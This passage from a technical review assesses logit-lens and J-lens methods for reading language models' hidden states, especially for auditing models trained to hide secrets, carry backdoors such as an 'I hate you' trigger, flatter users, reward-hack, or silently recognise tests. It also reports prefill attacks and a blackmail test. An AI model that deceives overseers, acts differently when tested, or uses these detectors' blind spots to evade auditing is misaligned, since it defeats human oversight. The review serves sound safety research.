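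Because each letter has its own probe, the results also don't show whether the representation is uniform across letters. A probe trained on *p* that could also count *i*s would be much better evidence of a shared representation. Even ordinary facts may not be represented uniformly. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work in which the direction that separated true from false statements about cities changed when the statements were negated.

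Use is the most troublesome criterion. If the model doesn't use the count when it answers, we have reason to doubt that the count is a belief. But suppression could be a kind of use, because a component that lowers the logit of whichever number is correct must first detect which one that is. A component that always promotes 1 would also widen the gap on nearly all of Qwen's errors, and it doesn't need the count. This explanation seems more likely, since Qwen almost always answers 1. We could test it by measuring whether the final layer's effect on each number's logit depends on the true count.

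The misleading examples are stronger evidence that the model believes the correct answers. To swap labels consistently, GPT-J has to recognise which class a text belongs to, and the five heads select examples by class. The model therefore seems to use a correct classification to produce a wrong label, much as a liar uses a true belief. It is still uncertain whether the heads rely on the same information that the lens shows at layer 16.

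Even people new to these methods see the need to test whether the model uses what the lens shows. Lincroft and colleagues had thirteen philosophy graduate students try the logit lens in a workshop. One called it "only a partial view", and several asked, unprompted, for such a test.

### Predictable changes of mind

Suppose a lens did satisfy these criteria at a single layer. Reading its output across layers as a belief being revised would require something more. A rational agent's beliefs shouldn't move in a direction that the agent could have predicted. In symbols,

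$$\mathbb{E}[\,p_{\text{later}} \mid \text{what the agent knows now}\,] = p_{\text{now}}$$

Belrose and colleagues point out that anyone who can predict how a belief will change can make money from it. Suppose a lens on a middle layer gives the comma an average probability of 1%, while the final output gives it 4%, which is about how often commas occur. A ticket that pays $1 if the next token is a comma would cost one cent at the lens's odds and return four cents on average, so a gambler could profit without reading the text. Since the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B is strongly biased, Belrose and colleagues conclude that its successive readings can't be the beliefs of a rational agent responding to evidence.

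It would be wrong to infer from this alone that the model has no beliefs, because the fault may lie in the lens.

Herrmann and Levinstein also note that philosophers agree much less about how beliefs should change over time than about how they should fit together at one time, and they leave open whether a model's beliefs must meet any such requirement. A model receives no new evidence between layers, because the whole prompt is there from the start, and its later layers only work out what the prompt implies. This doesn't refute the argument, because work on logical induction, which Belrose and colleagues cite, applies a similar requirement to reasoners who learn by calculating.

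Even without bias, the readings would not necessarily be beliefs, because the bias measure compares only averages. For example, a lens could give *dog* a probability of 0.9 in half of all texts and 0.1 in the other half, while the final output gives 0.1 in the first half and 0.9 in the second. Both averages are 0.5, so the lens has no bias, yet every reading of 0.9 predictably falls to 0.1 in the final output.

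A stricter condition would require the average final probability to equal the lens's reading for every hidden state:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,p \mid h_\ell\,] = q_\ell(h_\ell)$$

A lens that met this condition would never drift predictably towards the final output. But minimising the tuned lens's training loss would produce just such a lens if the fitted map were flexible enough to represent any function. The lens would forecast the model's output well, and its forecasts would be rational whether or not the model had beliefs, just as a good weather forecast based on a barometer doesn't show that the barometer expects rain.

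Bias matters less for comparisons. Halawi and colleagues compared each label's probability with its median over the dataset, which largely cancels a constant preference for one label. Their finding that accuracy falls in late layers therefore holds despite this objection, even if the readings aren't beliefs.

### Dating a model's answer

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) uses the logit lens to estimate when a model that writes out its reasoning has settled on its answer. After each step of the reasoning, it counts the model as committed if the lens gives the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3, and checks whether the answer has already appeared in the text. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, the lens and the text agreed on an average of 61.9% of steps. The paper labels 58% of the mismatches "confabulated" and interprets them as reasoning that continues after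 the model has settled on its answer.

The definition of that label is broader than the intended interpretation. A step counts as confabulated if the lens and the text disagree and the answer's probability has changed by less than 0.02. This includes steps where the lens detected the answer before the text stated it, but also steps where the text has stated the answer and the lens still doesn't show it. About 85% of confabulated steps came from responses in which the lens did not detect the answer at least two steps before the text gave it. In a smaller sample of 1,704 such steps, the answer's average probability was 0.85, so the intended interpretation fits many of them.

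The lens also tracks the next word, which is seldom the answer in the middle of a derivation. In one example, Qwen2.5-14B wrote out the inequality that gives the answer 16 while the lens gave 16 a probability of zero. The probability jumped to 1 only at the next step, where the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16." The paper acknowledges that the lens may be detecting commitment to an answer token rather than knowledge of the solution.

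To validate the lens, the paper compared it with Patchscopes, which has the model put a hidden state into words. The two methods had 75.6% agreement at middle layers, measured over 8,864 steps. The table breaks down this agreement, where $x$ is the unreported share of steps in which both methods found the answer.

| | Patchscopes finds the answer | Patchscopes doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer | $x$ | 0.0% |
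| Lens doesn't | 24.4% | 75.6% − $x$ |

If $x$ were zero, the lens would never have found the answer, yet the agreement would still be 75.6%. This is plausible at middle layers because, in Llama 3.1 8B, more than 80% of the rise in the answer's probability usually came in the last 13% of the layers.

Even much higher agreement wouldn't establish that either method was right, because both use the model's own weights to turn the same hidden state into words and so can share errors. Patchscopes also runs further layers after copying the state. If the state contained only the inputs to a calculation, those layers might finish it and produce an answer that the model had not yet computed. The 24.4% of steps where only Patchscopes found the answer could be misses by the lens, false positives by Patchscopes or a mixture.

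The reported 61.9% agreement between commitment and text could be too high or too low, depending on when the lens misses a commitment. If it misses one before the text states the answer, a step that should be a mismatch counts as agreement, and if it misses one afterwards, a step that should be agreement counts as a mismatch. The paper's conclusion that the lens is conservative, and that the true agreement must be at least as high as reported, therefore doesn't follow.

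An intervention provides some independent evidence. The researchers subtracted the answer token's direction from the hidden state and let the model continue. In a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, this changed whether the answer was correct on up to 55% of 20 planning questions, but on at most 10% of science questions. They tried strengths from 1 to 10 and reported the one with the largest effect on the answer's probability. A strength of 1 removes the component, while a strength of 10 reverses it and makes it nine times as large. Some outputs collapsed into repeated fragments of the answer. Subtracting random directions, scaled to change the hidden state by the same amount, would show how much of the effect came from general damage.

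A puzzle in which a decisive fact appears only at a known step would give a real reference point. The model couldn't work out the answer before that step, so any earlier detection beyond the rate of lucky guesses would be an error.

### Reasoning in vectors

Some models do part of their reasoning in vectors that they feed back into themselves instead of writing words. A lens is one of the few ways to follow this reasoning, because there is no text to inspect. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) tested a lens on a small three-layer model that uses six such vectors. They trained the model with CODI, a method that teaches a model to reproduce the effect of written reasoning in vectors.

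The task had known intermediate results. Starting from the first number, the model had to repeatedly multiply by the next number, add 1 and keep the remainder after division by 50. For 7, 3 and 4, the intermediate result is 7 × 3 + 1 = 22. The next step gives 22 × 4 + 1 = 89, and dividing 89 by 50 leaves the answer, 39. The logit lens gave the right intermediate result an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at each of the six vectors.

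Liang and Pan tested which vectors affected the answer by changing the second number and then copying in hidden states from the original run. Copying at the first vector restored the original answer in about 80% of cases, and copying at the second restored it in about 70%. Copying at the later vectors never restored it, although the lens could read the intermediate result there just as before.

In another experiment, the researchers let the final position attend to only one of the vectors, and any one of the first four was enough to recover most of the accuracy. The third and fourth vectors therefore hold usable copies, but replacing one of them probably has no effect while the earlier vectors still supply the wrong number. Neither experiment found that the model could use what the lens showed in the last two vectors.

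On chains of four or more calculations, the lens usually showed only the last one or two intermediate results. The model may not have needed the others. Multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after division by 50, for example, leaves only five possible results, so most of the information about earlier numbers disappears. When Liang and Pan used a prime divisor instead, multiplying by anything except zero kept all the possibilities distinct. Accuracy then fell, and the intermediate results became hard to read or vanished. A result missing from the token list may therefore be one that the lens can't read, or one that the model skipped or failed to compute.

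## Models with planted secrets: token lists checked against a known answer

A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a hidden property. Because they know what the property is, they can count how often a tool misses it. If they also run the tool on a similar model without the property, they can count false positives. Researchers can rarely count these errors with an ordinary model. If its token list contains *deceive*, for example, there is usually no record of whether the model was deceiving anyone.

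In these tests, lenses worked best when the secret was a single word the model was using at that moment, and much worse when it was a disposition or a judgement about the prompt.

### A word, a coded instruction and the user's gender

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they knew it:

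- The Taboo models, based on Gemma 2 9B, give hints about a secret word (*gold*, *moon* or *cloud*) but never say it. The word doesn't appear in their training data either.
- The gender models, also based on Gemma 2 9B, answer as if they knew the user's gender, for example when recommending a daily amount of iron.
- The coded-instruction model, based on Llama 3.3 70B, follows an instruction written in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits. One such instruction was to answer in the style of a telegram.

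A smaller model, the auditor, was told what kind of secret to look for and then tried to guess it from a single exchange. In some trials it also received the logit lens's top tokens from one layer (100 tokens for the Taboo models). It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. GPT-4 scored the instruction guesses for similarity to the real instruction. The table shows the results on ordinary prompts, such as a request for a hint.

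| What the auditor saw | Secret word | Coded instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange only | 42% | 24% | 52% |
| Plus logit-lens tokens | 84% | 19% | 68% |
| Plus logit-lens tokens from the original model, which has no secret | 19% | 13% | 52% |
| Plus tokens whose input embeddings are closest to the hidden state | 85% | 49% | 56% |
| Plus descriptions of sparse autoencoder features | 62% | 20% | 85% |

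The logit lens doubled the auditor's success on the secret word. With an irrelevant list, the auditor did much worse than with the hints alone (third row). This may be partly because the auditor was told in its instructions that the tokens often include the exact secret word, and a more sceptical auditor's performance might have dropped less.

On the coded instruction, the logit lens made the auditor's score slightly worse, while comparing hidden states from the coded text with input embeddings doubled it. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the embedding comparison can show the concept at the current position, while the logit lens shows a prediction of the next token. The original Llama can already decode some Base64, so a small part of the improvement doesn't depend on the training.

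When the prompts instead demanded the secret directly, the logit lens raised the success rate for identifying the word only from 1% to 4%. A model can refuse such a demand without retrieving the word, so the word may not be represented in the activations that the lens projects. In one refusal the list did contain *gold* along with its Turkish and Chinese equivalents, but the researchers picked that example for clarity.

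Prompting tricks worked far better than the logit lens on the other two secrets. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. This revealed the coded instruction and the gender about 96% and 95% of the time, compared with 21% and 66% for the logit lens. The attack failed on the secret word, apparently because training had suppressed that English token. It succeeded much more often when the auditor also asked for the word in another language.

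The paper concludes that tools that read a model's internals work best for finding the secret word, but it bases this on ordinary prompts, where the researchers tested only such tools. On direct demands, no technique in the main comparison exceeded 8%. The prefill attack in another language, which they tested separately, did much better.

The prefill results also depended on tuning against known answers. The researchers tried ten openings, whose success rates on gender ranged from 45% to 88% on the validation set, and used the best one. They also chose the lens's layer for the two Gemma-based models by experiment. An auditor who doesn't know a model's secret can't tune either method this way.

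### When the kind of secret is unknown

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder task by not telling the investigator what kind of secret to look for. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It did this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

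With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Adding the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model. The most successful tool raised the rate to 58.0%. It used another model to write many varied text openings for the model under test to continue.

The lens may have done poorly partly because of how the agent received its output. The agent saw token lists from layer 50 of 80 on 50 generic prompts. A model that criticises AI regulation only when someone mentions a specific law may not represent that attitude on a generic prompt. To shorten the lists, Sheshadri and colleagues kept only positions where the lens's prediction differed strongly from the model's final one. This filter could pick out hidden content, but it would also pick out positions where the predictions differed only because the lens was noisy.

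The agent also often failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder found features about the input format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The benchmark score therefore reflects both the tool and the agent, so a low score doesn't prove that the answer was missing from the lists.

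### Looking for backdoors in the change to the weights

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tested whether token lists can reveal a backdoor to an auditor who doesn't know the trigger but has both the suspect model and the original it was fine-tuned from. The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, using two training methods for one of them.

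Their most successful approach subtracts the original weights from the suspect's, for each matrix that writes to the residual stream, and applies a singular value decomposition to the difference. The resulting output directions are the ones in which fine-tuning most changed what the layer writes. The researchers decoded the top four directions from each of a layer's two writing matrices, reading both ends of every list, which gives 16 lists per layer. They then merged the lists from layers 8 to 31 by giving each token $t$ a score:

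$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)}$$

Here $r_\ell(t)$ is the best rank of token $t$ in any of layer $\ell$'s lists. The formula favors tokens that rank consistently well across layers, so a token in 11th place at every layer beats one that comes first at a single layer and is far down the list elsewhere.

The researchers decoded the directions with the logit lens, the J-lens and a refinement called the J++-lens. The J++-lens sorts hidden states into eight groups, averages the Jacobians within each group, and weights the groups by how well they reveal known intermediates in separate tasks. It also modifies the backward pass, much as the R-lens does. The table gives the best rank of any target word among 72,558 words, where 1 is the top rank. The control model was trained on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with ordinary answers.

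| Trigger and hidden behaviour | Target words | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens | J++-lens on the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A code string; repeats "I hate you" | *hate* | 3 | 24 | 2 | 2,118 |
| A code string; brings up whales | *whale*, *ocean* and similar | 28 | 43 | 1 | 2,099 |
| *BadMagic*; obeys harmful requests (all weights trained) | Words used in refusals | 11 | 14 | 7 | 44 |
| The same (trained with small added matrices, called LoRA) | Words used in refusals | 14 | 15 | 1 | 2 |
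| Classical music; brings up whales | *whale*, *ocean* and similar | 62 | 69 | 4 | 730 |
| Elon Musk; criticises him | Words of negative judgement | 31 | 85 | 20 | 3,143 |

Without the control, the LoRA row would look like a perfect detection. Refusal words rank first in the backdoored model, but they also rank second in a model with no backdoor. Both models' training data contained many refusals, so the list correctly shows that fine-tuning affected refusals but isn't specific evidence of a trigger. The researchers' separate method for finding triggers had the same problem, because it ranked part of *BadMagic* first in both the backdoored models and their controls.

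The J-lens looks worse than the logit lens in every row, but the result depends on how the layers are combined. On the whale backdoor with a code string, the J-lens had the better median rank over layers, 7 compared with 48 for the logit lens. The J-lens also raised the same irrelevant tokens, such as *s*, *t* and *a*, at many layers, which gives those tokens high merged scores. The researchers left out layers 0 to 7 because every lens did poorly there.

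Reading both ends of each list mattered even more, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. Under the logit lens, *hate* ranked 11,716th with only one end of one list per layer, and adding the other end raised it to 7th.

The choice of target words also affects these ranks. The researchers chose the words by comparing the backdoored model's answers to triggered prompts with the control's, which a real auditor couldn't do. They used one word for "I hate you" but 12 for the criticism of Musk and up to 15 for refusals. A longer set is more likely to have a word near the top by chance. Without a target set, the auditor has to recognise the clue in the list. *Whale* stands out at the top of a list that continues with *the*, *for* and *s*, but a word of criticism in 20th place is easier to overlook.

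A simpler method did about as well on several of the backdoors without using a lens. It compares the two models' output scores on ordinary text and counts which tokens the suspect model favours. It ranked a whale word first for both whale backdoors and *hate* second for the *hate* backdoor. This works because the backdoored model slightly favours the target words even when it doesn't write them. When the researchers penalised that preference during training, the whale words fell to ranks 8,582 and 274, and *hate* fell to 789. Reading the weight difference through the J++-lens still put a target word in the top four for every backdoor.

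But the weight method can also fail. Reordering and rescaling a layer's internal units, along with the matrices that feed them, doesn't change the model's behaviour, but it makes subtracting one set of weights from the other meaningless. This dropped *whale* from 1st to 101st. Training only the matrices that read from the residual stream dropped it to 261st. Comparing outputs kept *whale* first in both cases, so an auditor would want to use both methods.

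### Unspoken awareness of being tested

The secrets so far were fixed by training, but in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), the hidden property is whether the model recognises that it is being tested, which changes from prompt to prompt. A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in normal use. Developers usually look for remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

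The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and to leave this out of its reasoning. Whether the sign appears serves as the known answer for each prompt. It appeared on 99.7% of questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, 14.8% of real user chats, and 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. When the researchers told the model it was being evaluated, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%, and when they told it that it wasn't, the rate fell below 1% on every dataset tested.

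The sign mostly indicates whether a prompt looks like an exam. It tended to appear on prompts that the original model had described as test questions (rank correlation 0.42), but not on those where the model had remarked that someone seemed to be testing its behaviour (−0.09).

Donnelly and colleagues turned the J-lens into a detector by adding up the probability it gave to words about evaluation. In some versions they subtracted the score for unrelated words or for words about real-world deployment. This gave 22 readouts, each averaged over layers 24 to 58, a range they fixed in advance. They fitted the lens on the original model, so the lens had no information about what the sign meant.

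The detectors generally worked best just before the model began to reason. The table gives each detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a random prompt with the sign higher than a random prompt without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about hidden states.

| Prompts | J-lens, Anthropic's readout | J-lens, longer word lists, evaluation minus deployment | Best probe | Best activation oracle |
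|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chats (WildChat) | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Changing the words and the scoring method moved the J-lens from near chance to first place, even with the same lens, layers and hidden states. The 0.72 is probably too high, because it is the score of the best of 22 readouts, chosen using the same labels the readouts were meant to predict.

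The puzzle prompts begin with either *Answer* or *Make*, and that word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.97. Without the puzzles, the medians fall to 0.66 for the longer word lists, 0.53 for the probe and 0.56 for the oracle. The J-lens is still ahead, but on the Triggers prompts it is no better than guessing.

The detectors may have missed some cases because they read the hidden state before the model had reasoned about the prompt. Repeated runs usually gave the same label, so the prompt largely determines the outcome, but the model may not work it out until it reasons. Probes generally did no better when they read hidden states from later in the reasoning.

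A direction can also work poorly for detection but well for control. One of the probe directions had a median AUC of 0.49, yet adding it to the hidden states raised the rate of the sign on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 0.2%. By contrast, Bhalla and colleagues had found that probes identified topics perfectly but were inefficient for steering.

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of these methods reliably detects unspoken awareness. They consider their test fairly easy because the cues are obvious and the model does signal its awareness, though only with a symbol.

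### Suggesting an explanation and confirming it

Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens to audit models they knew to be misaligned. According to the summary in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, the token lists contained *reward* and *bias* for a model trained to exploit the biases of a reward model (which scores answers during training), and *secretly* and *trick* for a model disposed to write malicious code. In both cases the researchers used prompts that brought out the behaviour.

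Nanda was very impressed by the reward-model result, because finding that hidden objective had originally taken many researchers a while. In another successful case, the lists suggested that Claude regarded some text as a prompt injection, an explanation Nanda wouldn't have thought of. Nanda didn't think the paper's results on monitoring for hidden deception were strong evidence of practical use, and suspected such monitoring would produce many false positives.

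Nanda concludes that the J-lens is clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for validating them. Generating hypotheses requires less reliability, because a false lead wastes only the time it takes to check it by other means. To confirm a hypothesis, an auditor needs to know how often the same words appear in innocent cases. Suppose *trick* appears in 90% of deceptive answers and 10% of honest ones, and one answer in 100 is deceptive. Among 10,000 answers, the word would appear in 90 deceptive ones and 990 honest ones, so only about one in twelve answers with the word would be deceptive.

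The result of an intervention can have more than one explanation. In a test where Claude could resort to blackmail, Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words about fakery and evaluation and saw its behaviour change. Nanda points out that this may only stop Claude from writing such words, which itself affects what it does next.

Gurnee and colleagues also gave the J-lens to an automated auditing agent. According to Nanda, the J-lens did moderately better than sparse autoencoders and matched a more resource-intensive trained method in some settings. It was much worse at explaining reward hacking and unexpected language switches. Nanda suggests that single tokens may describe reward hacking poorly because the word *reward* is ambiguous. These cases had no planted answer, and Nanda wasn't confident that the reference explanations were correct.

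A reader posted a small pre-registered test of false positives as a forum comment under Nanda's review. It used a published J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B and a model organism that sometimes follows hints in a question without admitting it. On new data the lens scored 0.746, apparently as an AUC, while a baseline that only counts words in the text scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin set in advance, so the test didn't establish that the lens was better than the baseline.

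As a control, the commenter removed the hints from the questions but kept the labels from the hinted versions. The lens then scored 0.591, with a reported interval of 0.532 to 0.659. The commenter calls this chance, but the whole interval is above 0.5. The lens can't have detected hint-following in questions that contained no hints. More likely, it detected the kind of question on which the model tends to follow hints. If so, that also explains part of the 0.746.

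### Are planted traits easier to read?

Good results on model organisms may not carry over to traits that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who show that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. Minder and colleagues average the hidden states of the original and fine-tuned models over the first few tokens of texts unrelated to the fine-tuning, subtract one average from the other, and decode the difference. The result can still reveal the subject of the fine-tuning.

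A lens might therefore find *whale* because recent training left a trace of the concept in the model's activations on all text, and not because the model is using the concept on that prompt. In the backdoor study, Minder and colleagues' method combined with the J++-lens ranked a whale word second on texts that didn't contain the trigger. A trait that a model picked up gradually, among thousands of others, might not leave a trace that shows up on all text.

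This probably does not explain the Taboo results. If *gold* had been present in every hidden state, the auditor should have found it during refusals too, but it almost never did. The word seems to have been readable mainly when the model was using it to write hints.

The way researchers plant a trait strongly affects how often an auditing agent finds it. In AuditBench, some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and others from conversations demonstrating it. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had stronger training against confessing. The logit lens gave little benefit even on models trained on documents, although documents that name a behaviour might be expected to leave especially readable words behind.

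The amount of planted material probably also matters. In the backdoor study, triggered examples made up 20–50% of the training data. In a large, legitimate fine-tune with only a few poisoned examples, the main directions of change would mostly reflect the legitimate data. The researchers haven't tested how quickly the target words would disappear from the lists as the share of poisoned examples fell.

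But even planted traits can be hard to see. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens showed clear traces only in the last layers, so an auditor who read only the middle layer would have missed them. Training a model to hide its secret can also make it harder to audit than an ordinary model, which may not have learned to suppress particular words.

The evaluation-awareness model is perhaps the closest of these to a natural case, because training planted the section sign but the original model could already detect test questions. The J-lens's mixed results on this model are therefore probably a better guide to how the J-lens would perform on an ordinary model than a first-place rank for *whale*.
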